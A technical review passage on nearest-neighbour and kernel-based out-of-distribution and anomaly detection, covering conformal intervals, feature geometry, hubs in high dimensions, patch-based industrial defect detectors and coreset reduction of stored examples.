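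Cross-validation doesn't help much in detecting that a query is far from all the stored examples, because it measures how well those examples predict one another. The program leaves out each example in turn, predicts its output from the others, and averages the squared errors using the query's weights. For the outputs 10, 14 and 12, the root-mean-square error is 4.9 at the query 2 and 5.9 at the query 6. Cross-validation is better at finding bad examples. Shulman (2025), in *Robust Local Polynomial Regression with Similarity Kernels*, notes that local regression is sensitive to outliers and high-leverage points, and proposes weights that depend on the outputs as well as the inputs. Atkeson and colleagues ignored any example whose standardised leave-one-out error exceeded 2.57. Total weight and leverage would miss such an example, because they don't use the outputs.

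### Kernel density and Gaussian processes

Total weight is a density estimate apart from a constant. A Gaussian kernel density estimate in d dimensions is

p̂(q) = T / [n (2π)^(d/2) h^d],

and everything in it except T is the same for every query. A detector that flags low T therefore flags low estimated density, as one that flags high r_k does. The k-th distance fixes the number of neighbours and measures the radius they need, whereas the kernel fixes the radius and adds up the neighbours. When h is small, the nearest example dominates the sum and T ranks queries almost exactly as r_1 does. At the query 6, for instance, √(−2h² ln T) is 2.99, while r_1 is 3.

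A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are correlated, with the kernel giving the correlation. The predictive variance of the function at q is

k(q, q) − k_qᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_q,

where k_q lists the kernel values between the query and the stored inputs, and K holds those between the stored inputs themselves. With the same Gaussian kernel and σ² = 0.1, this is 0.08 at the query 2 and 0.9998 at the query 6. It can't go above 1, the variance before any data arrive, so it hardly distinguishes a query at 6 from one at 60. Total weight does distinguish them, at least until the numbers become too small for the computer to store.

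The Gaussian process handles duplicates better. Storing 100 copies of the point 3 raises T at the query 6 from 0.011 to 1.1, although the copies add no information about inputs near 6. The predictive variance stays at 0.9998 because the matrix inverse accounts for the correlation among the copies. However, exact calculation with a large stored set requires a lot of computation. Vijayakumar and colleagues include the computation needed to add data among their reasons for preferring local models.

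### Localised conformal prediction

Conformal methods can also produce prediction intervals. The standard version finds roughly the 90th percentile of the errors on calibration examples and puts a margin of that size around every prediction. Suppose half of the examples come from a quiet region with errors below 1, and half from a noisy region with errors of up to 10. The margin then covers every example in the quiet region but only 80% of those in the noisy one.

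Localised conformal prediction, which *DANCE* (2026) attributes to Guan, gives more weight to calibration errors near the query. The share of calibration example i is

K(q, x_i) / [K(q, q) + Σ K(q, x_j)],

with the sum running over all the calibration examples. A query in the noisy region now gets a wide interval and one in the quiet region a narrow interval.

The term K(q, q) gives the query a share too. Its own error is unknown, so the method has to allow for an arbitrarily large one. With a Gaussian kernel K(q, q) is 1, and the query's share is 1/(1 + T), where T is now the total weight of the calibration examples. If this share exceeds the permitted error rate α, the interval has no finite limit. That happens when

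T < (1 − α)/α,

or T < 9 for a 90% interval. The weighted average conceals a lack of data by dividing by T alone. Adding the query to the denominator brings the warning back, as an interval so wide that nobody could mistake it for a confident answer.

These simple weighted intervals don't automatically cover 90% of ID queries, because the weights themselves depend on the query. The version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores average coverage by adjusting α separately for each candidate output. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) instead centres the kernel on a random point near the query, which gives exact average coverage and approximate coverage within each neighbourhood. The price is that two runs on the same query can return different intervals. (*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) turns the randomised version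 into a p-value.)

*Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) proves that, under smoothness conditions, any shortfall in coverage at a given input vanishes as h goes to zero. This result is less useful than it sounds because, with a fixed calibration set, shrinking h also shrinks T and can make the interval infinite, and an infinite interval always contains the right answer. No conformal guarantee covers OOD queries, so a very wide interval for one is only a helpful by-product of the weights.

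### A robot that waits for data

Schaal and Atkeson used local prediction intervals to decide when a robot was ready to try something new. The task was devil sticking, a form of juggling in which two hand sticks bat a third back and forth. Locally weighted regression predicted the stick's next state from ten numbers, five describing its current state and five describing the robot's throw.

The robot began with default throws that were far too poor for steady juggling. It repeated them with small variations until it had a cluster of data for each hand, then took the stored throw with the narrowest prediction interval as its starting target. Once the intervals around a target were narrow enough, the program moved the target towards a throw that the other hand could return. When the intervals became too wide, it stopped and collected more data. After about 40 trials the two hands could cooperate,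 and runs soon reached 1,200 consecutive hits. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning for Control*, later reported a longest run of more than 2,000 hits, or 15 minutes of juggling.

An earlier controller on the same robot had managed runs of up to 100 hits, but needed about 100 hits of specially prepared training data to start. It tried to correct each error in a single throw, which often required violent movements. The new controller spread corrections over several throws, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the prediction intervals. The robot had also learned only a narrow range of situations, and Schaal and Atkeson report that it could not cope with larger disturbances. This seems expected, since the method only extends its knowledge from the edge of the data it already has.

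### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists who predict the properties of molecules call the region where a model is reliable its applicability domain. *From QSAR to deep learning*, which predicts whether compounds cause mutations, accepts a query only if at least k training compounds are sufficiently similar to it, where k is the number of neighbours used by its nearest-neighbour model. The similarity cut-off is the 75th percentile of similarities in the training data. This rule is a total-weight test with a kernel that equals 1 inside the cut-off and 0 outside it. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) gives each training compound its own threshold to allow for uneven data, a problem that LOF also addresses.

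A distance test doesn't detect every cause of an unreliable answer. *PROFIS*, a paper on designing new molecules, distinguishes between distance from the training data and closeness to the classifier's decision boundary. A molecule can have many near neighbours and still be hard to classify because their labels differ.

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compared kernel density with prediction error for four types of model on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset. A prediction counted as out of domain when the typical error was worse than a naïve model's, and low density was a useful guide to where this happened. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) then set density cut-offs in the same way for models of 33 properties. Because the definition depends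 on error, a material can be in domain for one model and out of domain for another trained on the same data, so each model needs its own cut-off.

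## The features in which distance is measured

All of these methods assume that inputs close together are alike. That is reasonable for the ten numbers that describe a juggling throw, but not for raw photographs. If a picture of black (0) and white (1) stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every pixel changes by 1. A blank grey picture differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so it is half as far from the original as the shifted picture is.

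Comparing sentences by the words they contain has a similar weakness. "What's my balance?" and "How much money do I have?" mean the same thing but share no words, while "What's my horoscope?" shares two of its three words with the first question.

Estimating density from pixels can go wrong too. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD. A detector that used the likelihood of the pixels under a generative model had an AUROC of 9.1%, which means that in about 91% of pairs with one image from each dataset, it rated the house number as more typical than the CIFAR-10 photograph. A single Gaussian fitted to the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, had an AUROC between 98.3% and 99.7%.

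The usual encoder is an image classifier without its last layer, so the feature vector is the output of the penultimate layer. The last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training on dogs and cats has to make the earlier layers map dog images to one region and cat images to another, wherever the animal appears in the frame. Training doesn't determine where the features of a tractor image fall, however, and a detector can flag the tractor only if they fall outside both regions.

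### Neighbour distance on learned features

Before 2022, the standard distance-based detector modelled each class in feature space as a Gaussian and used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Sun and colleagues found that the features of each class failed a statistical test of normality, and tried r_k, which assumes no particular distribution. They compared the two distances on networks with ordinary training and on networks with contrastive training, which pulls the features of photographs of the same class together.

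| Average FPR95 | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 29.15% | 37.94% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 11.07% | 16.52% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 54.68% | 87.43% |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 38.47% | 63.24% |

In the first row, Mahalanobis distance did better than neighbour distance on three of the five OOD datasets, including house numbers, where it accepted 9% of the images compared with 28%. Its average was worse because it accepted 68% of one set of scenes and 84% of another. With contrastive training, neighbour distance did better on every dataset except house numbers.

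On ImageNet with ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 97% of the OOD photographs in three of the four datasets. A detector that accepted 95% of all inputs at random would have done better. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which make the Gaussian assumption harder to satisfy. These results are from 2022, and later versions of the Mahalanobis detector are stronger.

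Good features weren't enough for every local method to do well. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 features, LOF had an FPR95 of 40.06%, slightly worse than the 37.26% of principal component analysis, a global method. But LOF's AUROC was ten points higher, so it ranked most inputs well and did badly mainly at the FPR95 threshold.

### Scaling features to unit length

Neighbour distance worked only because Sun and colleagues scaled the feature vectors to length 1. On ImageNet with contrastive training, scaling cut the FPR95 by 61.05 points to 38.47%. Without scaling, it must have been about 99.5%, which is worse than accepting inputs at random.

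Scaling feature vectors to length 1 helps because ID photographs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD ones, and distances between long vectors are large even when the vectors point in similar directions. Suppose a stored example is (10, 0). An ID query at (20, 0) points in the same direction but is 10 away. An OOD query at (3, 4) points in a different direction but is 8.1 away, so the detector rates it less likely to be OOD. After scaling, the ID query is at distance 0 and the OOD query at 0.89.

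For unit-length vectors at an angle θ,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so the detector now compares directions only. This discards some useful information, because a short vector is itself a sign of an OOD input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a detector that uses both, adding a term for the length to one for the direction.

Scaling also doesn't correct the excessively high values that OOD inputs can produce in a few features. When Sun and colleagues capped these values, the FPR95 on ImageNet fell further, from 38.47% to 26.45%.

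### Contrastive training

Ordinary training, with the cross-entropy loss, raises the score of the correct class above the others. A class can satisfy that while it is spread over a wide region. Supervised contrastive training works on the distances themselves. For an image with unit-length vector z and another image of the same class with vector z⁺, the loss is

−log [exp(z·z⁺/t) / Σ exp(z·z_j/t)],

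where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including z⁺. The program averages this over every same-class image in the batch. Sun and colleagues set the temperature t to 0.1.

Suppose the batch contains one other image of the same class and one of a different class. If their similarities to z are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss drops to 0.0003. The network therefore learns to make each class compact and keep the classes apart.

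Compact classes help because they allow a lower threshold. If 95% of ID photographs are within 0.6 of their k-th neighbour, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 accepts an OOD photograph at 0.5. If contrastive training reduces the 95% distance to 0.2 and the OOD photograph stays at 0.5, the threshold can drop to 0.2 and the detector rejects the photograph.

The improvement in FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07% on CIFAR-10 probably isn't all due to the contrastive loss, because Sun and colleagues trained the contrastive network for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 over the four datasets fell by 16 points with contrastive training, but the FPR95 for textures rose from 10.90% to 15.55%.

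The choice of layer also affects detection. Contrastive training usually adds a small extra layer, the projection head, and computes the loss on its output. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, this output had 128 dimensions. They got better results on every OOD dataset with features from the layer before the projection head, which had 2,048 dimensions on ImageNet. They think the projection head loses information that the detector needs.

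### When classes collapse

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes neural collapse, which can occur when a classifier trains for long enough. The features of each class concentrate around a single mean, and the class means are as far apart as possible. The paper says that this strong separation can help OOD detection, though the compression may remove variety that the network needs to generalise.

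*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that pulling each class's features together makes detection worse. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, adding CenterLoss, a penalty for features that lie far from the centre of their class, lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. It also slightly raised classification accuracy.

This is weak evidence. Ray ran the version without the penalty only once, and five runs with the penalty ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, so much of the 1.17-point difference could be luck. The detector also used Mahalanobis distance, followed by a small network trained on OOD images. Ray gives two explanations. One is that tight classes distort the estimated covariance, which neighbour distance doesn't use. The other, that tight classes leave less room between them for OOD inputs, could also apply to neighbour distance.

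Researchers also disagree about what Haas and colleagues showed. *Controlling Neural Collapse* cites their work as evidence that collapse can help detection, whereas *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it for the view that nearly collapsed features harm detection. According to Ray, Haas and colleagues found that scaling features to unit length, which also brings on collapse early, improves detection.

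Compression could plausibly both help and hurt detection. It lowers the threshold, but it also removes information that doesn't help tell the training classes apart. For example, a network that has learned only what separates cats from dogs may give a tractor much the same features as a dog. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes some detectors' failure to catch simple geometric differences to this loss of information.

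### Why distances become alike in high dimensions

Even good features may number in the thousands, and distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose two points each have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). For d = 2,048, these are 4,096 and 128, so the distance is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 1. In three dimensions the standard deviation is also about 1, but the mean distance is only about 2.3.

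In a stored set of 50,000 such points, the nearest to a typical query would be about 60 away and the farthest about 68. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives a similar example, with 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube. A smaller cube containing just ten of them needs sides 99.58% as long as the whole cube's.

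*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that when stored points are almost equally far from an input, a little noise is likely to change which one is nearest. This is a serious problem for a k-NN classifier, which copies its neighbours' labels. It matters less for a detector, which uses only the distance, because the distance hardly changes when one neighbour replaces another.

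Concentration can help a detector. In 2,048 dimensions, if OOD points vary 10% more than ID points in every coordinate, their distances to the stored points average 67.3 instead of 64, a gap of about three standard deviations. But a difference confined to a few features barely changes the distance when there are many dimensions. Shifting an OOD point by 5 standard deviations in a single coordinate raises a typical distance from about 2.3 to 5.6 in three dimensions, but only from 64 to 64.2 in 2,048.

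### Hubs

High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, stored points that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) counts how often each point appears in the others' neighbour lists. Among 20,000 Gaussian points in 32 dimensions, a few hubs appear very often and many points, called antihubs, never appear, whereas the counts are much more even in four dimensions.

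The cause in the Gaussian case is simple. Two random vectors x and y in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖².

A stored point slightly closer to the centre is slightly closer to almost every query. The distances differ so little that this is enough to put it on many neighbour lists. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this. Deleting these hubs doesn't help either, because the next most central points take their place.

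A few stored examples can therefore influence the scores of many queries, so a bad example does more damage if it is a hub. In an extreme case, the score stops reflecting what ID data look like. The centre of a 2,048-dimensional Gaussian is about 45 from every stored point, while the stored points are about 64 from one another, so a query at the centre gets a lower r_k than any ID query. Yet ID points almost never fall near the centre, because the region is so small, even though the density is highest there. Something similar may have happened with the unscaled ImageNet features, since the OOD vectors were shorter than the ID ones.

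Salvy and colleagues trace hubs to differences in density, since a point's neighbours tend to lie on its denser side. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) instead claims that hubs arise from high-dimensional geometry whatever the distribution. Salvy and colleagues' counterexample is points spread evenly over a sphere, which have no hubs in any number of dimensions because no point is more central than another. Scaling real features to unit length puts them on a sphere but doesn't spread them evenly, and Salvy and colleagues still find hubs among them.

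Their remedy is to adjust each distance for how crowded its two ends are:

adjusted distance = ‖x − y‖ / √(μ_x μ_y),

where μ_x is the mean distance from x to its own nearest neighbours. A hub has a small μ, so the adjustment moves it away from everything else. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating the adjustment reduced hubs more than the other methods they tried, on all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder. They designed their version for judging generated images, however, and LOF's poor result shows that correcting for local density doesn't always help a detector.

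### Intrinsic dimension

The figures for Gaussian points overstate the problem because real features don't fill the space. Suppose only ten coordinates vary and the other 2,038 are constant. The distances are then the same as for a ten-dimensional Gaussian, about 4.4 with a standard deviation of about 1. Rotating the data so that every coordinate varies wouldn't change them. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of directions in which they vary, and Salvy and colleagues note that hubs depend on this number, not on the number of coordinates. Compressing 2,048 features to 512 therefore doesn't reduce hubs unless it also discards information.

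We can estimate the intrinsic dimension of the data around a point from the distances to its neighbours. If a ball centred on the point contains eight times as many examples when its radius doubles, the data there are roughly three-dimensional, because 2³ = 8.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, estimated intrinsic dimension from 50 neighbours of each point. They found that neither intrinsic dimension nor class compactness was enough to explain how well Mahalanobis detectors worked, but the product of the two measures was a good predictor. Detection needed more compact classes when the intrinsic dimension was lower. This trade-off could be one reason studies of collapse disagree. It is less clear whether it also holds for neighbour distance, since the paper tested it only on Mahalanobis detectors.

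### Subspace nearest neighbours

Ghosal and colleagues try to keep irrelevant features from obscuring the relevant ones. A classifier normally computes the score for class c by multiplying each feature h_j by a weight w_cj and summing the products. Their method, subspace nearest neighbours, sums only the s largest products. If the products for "dog" are 3, 2, 0.1 and −1 and s is 2, the score is 5 instead of 4.1. The network trains on these scores with the usual cross-entropy loss, so it learns to recognise each class from a small subset of features.

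The name is slightly misleading, because only the classifier uses the subsets. The detector scales the whole feature vector to unit length and computes r_k as before. Any benefit comes from how training changed the features.

With CIFAR-100 as ID, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, and classification accuracy stayed at about 75%. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, FPR95 fell from 58.34% to 50.10%, about the same as the energy score's 50.64%. The energy score uses only the classifier's raw outputs and needs no stored set.

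Ghosal and colleagues got the best results using about a quarter of the features for each class. Performance deteriorated with only 5%. When they chose a quarter of the features at random, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 42.21%. With the least relevant quarter, it was 63.96%, worse than with ordinary training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from which features the network uses rather than how many.

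Their theorem provides little evidence on this. It gives a lower bound on the gap between the estimated densities of ID and OOD regions. The bound can fall as the number of features rises, but this doesn't prove that the gap itself shrinks.

### General-purpose encoders

Sun and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues trained their encoders on the ID classes. By 2025, an operator could often use a general encoder instead, trained on a large and varied collection of images. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested neighbour distance on DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. With ImageNet as ID, the average FPR95 was 29.27%, compared with 38.47% for Sun and colleagues' contrastive network on OOD photographs from the same four sources, though the two networks also differ in architecture.

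Encoders trained to match images with captions did much worse. SigLIP, for instance, had an FPR95 of 54.23%, even though Zhao and colleagues reported the best of four scores for encoders of this type. They suggest that captions describe images only in general terms, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve fine detail.

On two supposedly harder datasets, they report an FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.17% for SigLIP. The 8.9% deserves some caution because one of the two datasets was NINCO, on which Barkley and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 91% with a large DINOv3 encoder. An AUROC of that size usually goes with a much higher FPR95. However, they used different detectors and only 200 ImageNet classes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

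A general encoder may do well because it has already learned to recognise many of the things that count as OOD. If it has seen plenty of foxes, it is less likely to place one among the dogs. Such broad training may also inflate benchmark results, since OOD inputs in actual use could be things the encoder has never seen.

Training the encoder further on the ID classes can undo some of the benefit. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four OOD datasets, possibly because fine-tuning removes detail that doesn't help to classify ImageNet photographs. But not every fine-tuned encoder is a poor choice. Janiak and colleagues tested neighbour distance on 12 encoders trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets ranged from 30.1% to 50.0%. The best was a large CLIP model, which had originally learned from captions.

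Larger general encoders tend to supply better features. Barkley and colleagues compared the single Gaussian with a local detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features instead of measuring neighbour distance. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and other photographs as near-OOD data, the Gaussian's average AUROC rose from 70.7% with the smallest DINOv3 encoder to 88.7% with the largest they tested, and the local detector's rose from 61.4% to 88.2%. The gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5.

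They found a similar pattern in text. To get one vector per sentence, they averaged a language model's internal features over the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words). One test used requests to a virtual assistant, and the OOD requests were for things it couldn't do. The two detectors had AUROCs of 79.1% and 81.5% with BERT, an encoder from 2018, and about 90% with Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. The newer features weren't better for telling film reviews from other kinds of text, where the Gaussian reached 96.5% with BERT and 95.1% with Qwen3-4B.

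## Building, shrinking and searching the stored set

Even with good features, a detector can fail because of what is in its stored set. In factory inspection, for example, detectors store small pieces of photographs, often hundreds of thousands of them, and a single bad piece can hide a defect.

### Storing patches and mapping defects

A scratch that covers 0.5% of a photograph may barely change a feature vector for the whole picture. PatchCore, the method from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), instead stores a vector for each small region, or patch, of photographs of flawless products. It takes features from the middle layers of an image classifier because the deepest layers lose local detail and are biased towards ImageNet's classes. According to *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024), PatchCore joins the outputs of two layers and combines each patch's features with those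 of neighbouring patches, which makes the features less sensitive to slight shifts in the product's position.

The program inspects a new photograph by measuring the distance from each patch in it to the nearest stored patch. These distances, arranged by patch position, form an anomaly map, on which a scratch shows up as a group of high values. The highest value is the score for the whole photograph.

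Suppose a photograph has 784 patches in a 28 × 28 grid, and a scratch crosses three of them. If those three have distances of 5, 6 and 7 and all the others have a distance of 1, the mean is 1.02, almost the same as for a flawless product, but the maximum is 7. However, when the maximum is used, one odd patch is enough to cause a false alarm. If each normal patch had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 54% of flawless photographs would contain at least one that did. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCon*, instead average the highest 0.5% of values, which here is about four patches.

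An inspector may also want the outline of the defect. To draw it, *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the map, marks everything above a threshold, joins marked areas separated by small gaps, and fills enclosed holes. It sets the threshold by keeping an eighth of the training photographs out of the stored set and multiplying the 95th percentile of those photographs' patch distances by 1.3 to 1.5. The method often misses hair-thin scratches and missing parts, such as the contents of an empty vial. Missing parts are probably hard to detect because a patch of empty background can closely match background stored from elsewhere.

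### Greedy k-centre selection

The 200 to 300 training photographs of a typical product give about 200,000 patch vectors, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). Many are near-duplicates. PatchCore reduces them to a smaller set, or coreset, by greedy k-centre selection. (The k in this name is the number of examples to keep, which is m here to avoid confusion with the k of r_k.)

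1. Select one example to start with.
2. For every other example, compute the distance to the nearest selected one.
3. Select the example for which this distance is largest.
4. Update the distances and repeat step 3 until there are m examples.

If the program starts with 0 from the ten numbers in the LOF example (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13), it next selects 13, the farthest number. It then selects 7, which is 6 away from its nearest selected number, 13. Next it selects 5, 9 and 11 in some order, since each is 2 away from its nearest selected number. The six selected numbers include the whole sparse group but only one member of the dense group.

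The largest distance from any discarded example to the selected ones is the covering radius ρ, which is 0.4 here. By the triangle inequality, the nearest-neighbour distance after the reduction, r_1′, satisfies

r_1 ≤ r_1′ ≤ r_1 + ρ,

so no query's score can rise by more than 0.4. The greedy choice isn't always the best one, but its ρ is at most twice the smallest possible. The m selected examples and the farthest discarded one are m + 1 points, all at least ρ apart. With any other choice of m centres, two of these points must share a nearest centre, and it can't be closer than ρ/2 to both.

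This guarantee covers only r_1. Greedy selection thins dense regions much more than sparse ones, so r_k no longer reflects the original density. For example, the query 0.2 was in the middle of the dense group, but its second neighbour in the reduced set is 5, at a distance of 4.8. Greedy selection therefore suits k = 1, or a small k if the reduced set is still dense.

The standard method is also slow. Keeping 2,000 of 200,000 vectors takes about 400 million distance calculations, and doubling the number of photographs quadruples that figure if the percentage kept stays the same. *LUMIN* (2026) contrasts this with random selection, which needs no distances and can draw its sample in one pass through the data, but does not limit how far a discarded example may be from the retained ones. The standard method also gathers all the candidates before it selects any. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026)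 avoids this by building a similar set within a fixed amount of memory.

### Patch detectors on DINOv2 and DINOv3

*AnomalyDINO* (2024) kept the nearest-patch comparison but took its features from DINOv2. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) lists results for both methods with very few stored photographs on two benchmarks, MVTec-AD and VisA. MVTec-AD has 15 kinds of objects and textures, while VisA has larger photographs and more complex defects.

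| Image-level AUROC | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, 1 photograph | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| AnomalyDINO, 1 photograph | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| PatchCore, 4 photographs | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| AnomalyDINO, 4 photographs | 97.7% | 92.6% |

AnomalyDINO did better with one photograph than PatchCore did with four. With all the training photographs, PatchCore reaches 99.1% on MVTec-AD, which leaves little room for improvement. ProCon, which also uses DINOv2, reaches 99.8%. ProCon's lead is larger on VisA (99.2% compared with PatchCore's 95.1%) and on Real-IAD, a larger benchmark with 30 categories (93.2% compared with 89.4%). Much of the gain on VisA seems to come from the encoder, because Chae and colleagues got 97.8% there with a plain nearest-patch score on DINOv2 features.

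The rest comes from how ProCon scores a patch. A defect may lie close to one stored patch, which gives it a low r_1. ProCon instead averages the vectors of the five nearest stored patches, with weights that fall with distance, and uses the query's distance from that average as the score. Suppose there are two neighbours in one dimension, with positions measured from the patch being scored. A normal patch has neighbours at −1 and 1, and a defect has neighbours at 0.8 and 1.5. The normal patch has an r_1 of 1 and the defect has 0.8, so r_1 wrongly ranks the normal patch as more suspicious. The normal patch's weighted average is at 0, so its new score is 0. With weights of exp(−distance²), the defect's average is at 0.92, so its score is 0.92 and it now ranks higher. ProCon repeats this with five differently selected sets for each of four encoder layers, so it searches 20 stored sets per photograph.

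Roming and colleagues' SuperADD uses DINOv3 and reduces the stored set by density. For each vector, it counts how many of the 100 nearest neighbours are closer than the average neighbour distance, then keeps the vectors with the lowest counts. On MVTec AD 2, a harder benchmark, they report an F1 score of 57.4% for marking defective pixels, compared with 47.8% for the DINOv2 method it builds on and 3.7% for PatchCore. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of marked pixels that are defective and the share of defective pixels that are marked. It depends on the threshold as well as the distances, so PatchCore's low score may make its distances look worse than they are.

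*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, 2026) describes DINOSaur, a DINOv3 detector that keeps a separate coreset for each position in the photograph and compares a patch only with those stored for nearby positions. On a 14 × 14 grid it searches at most 49 of the 196 positions, so it does a quarter of the comparisons. It takes 92 milliseconds per photograph on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for use inside machines, compared with 119 for PatchCore. Each product's stored set is about 7 MB.

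These systems can often discard most of their vectors. Chae and colleagues measured how well ProCon located defects when it kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the patches. Pixel-level average precision rose from 73.0% to 73.6% on MVTec-AD and stayed at 52.3% on VisA. Weatherly and Lin found a larger effect, as average AUROC was 78.0% at 1% and 81.6% at 20%. But DINOSaur stores at least 20 vectors per position, so the 1%, 2.5% and 5% settings all store the same number for a product with 250 photographs.

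### When random thinning is harmless

A random sample of the stored set is often enough for whole-image detectors. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the feature vectors from their contrastive network and reduced k from 1,000 to 10.

| | All features, k = 1,000 | Random 1%, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average FPR95 | 38.47% | 39.18% |
| Average AUROC | 90.91% | 90.55% |
| Time per image | 10.47 ms | 7.04 ms |

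With ordinary training, FPR95 fell slightly, from 54.68% to 54.32%. Detection with the 1% sample took 7.04 ms, the same as the energy score, which requires no search, so searching the sample added no measurable time. The saving in memory is larger. At four bytes per number, 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers occupy about 10.5 GB, and 1% of them occupy about 105 MB.

As the density formula implies, r_k stays about the same when k shrinks in proportion to the stored set, but becomes noisier. The number of examples in a ball typically varies by 3% when the expected number is 1,000 and by 32% when it is 10. But if the features have an intrinsic dimension of 10, a 32% error in the count changes the radius by only about 3%.

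Random thinning can lose rare normal cases. If 50 of a million stored photographs show a rare breed of dog, a random 1% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them. A detector with k = 1 could then wrongly flag every new photograph of that breed. With k = 1,000, the 50 photographs were already too few to supply the k-th neighbour, so losing them makes little difference. Sun and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that random thinning is safe for a detector that relies on the single nearest example, as PatchCore does. *Towards Total Recall* shows that random selection misses whole clusters that greedy selection keeps.

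Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) faced this problem in *Far Away in the Deep Space* while trying to find unfamiliar objects in photographs of roads. They stored 100,000 local features and used the mean distance to the three nearest neighbours. To preserve the balance between categories of object, they proposed running greedy selection separately within each category. A benchmark average would barely change if a rare category were lost.

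### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares the query with every stored vector. Sun and colleagues used exact search for their timings, with the software library Faiss. They say approximate methods can search billions of images in milliseconds.

A common approximate method groups the stored vectors into cells, each around its own centre, and searches only the cells whose centres are closest to the query. With a million vectors in 1,000 equal cells, searching ten cells takes 1,000 comparisons with centres and 10,000 with vectors, about 1% of the comparisons in an exact search. The method saves no memory, and it misses a neighbour that lies just across the border in a cell it didn't search.

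Missing a neighbour can raise r_k but never lower it. If the nearest distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and k = 2, the correct score is 2. Missing the first neighbour raises the score to 3, while missing the fourth doesn't change it. For a stored set of good examples and a fixed threshold, approximate search can therefore cause false alarms, but it can't make the detector miss an OOD input that exact search would catch. For a set of known attacks, where a small distance is suspicious, the same error can let an attack through.

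An operator can restore the intended false-alarm rate by setting the threshold with the same approximate search. However, this may raise the threshold, so some OOD inputs that exact search would catch can pass. Compressing the vectors to save memory has a different effect, because rounding can increase or decrease a distance.

### Defects in the stored set

*When More References Hurt* (Kalantary and Khoramdel, 2026) measures how much defective examples in the stored set harm an AnomalyDINO-style detector of defects in steel strip. They began with 51,200 patches from eight defect-free photographs and replaced some with an equal number of defective patches. They scored the detector by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when defective patches rank above normal ones.

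| Share of defective patches | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.103 |
| 0.5% (256 patches) | 0.076 |
| 5% | 0.063 |
| 20% | 0.059 |

More than half of the total loss came from the first 256 patches. With k = 1, one example of each common defect is enough to hide similar ones, so further copies add little to the loss.

They then tested a situation that a factory might face, with two trusted photographs and eight unchecked ones. About 9.5% of the unchecked patches touched a defect. The program measured the distance from each unchecked patch to the nearest trusted patch and discarded the farthest 20%. This removed 78% of the defective patches and reduced their share of the remainder to 2.6%, but nearly two-thirds of the discarded patches were normal.

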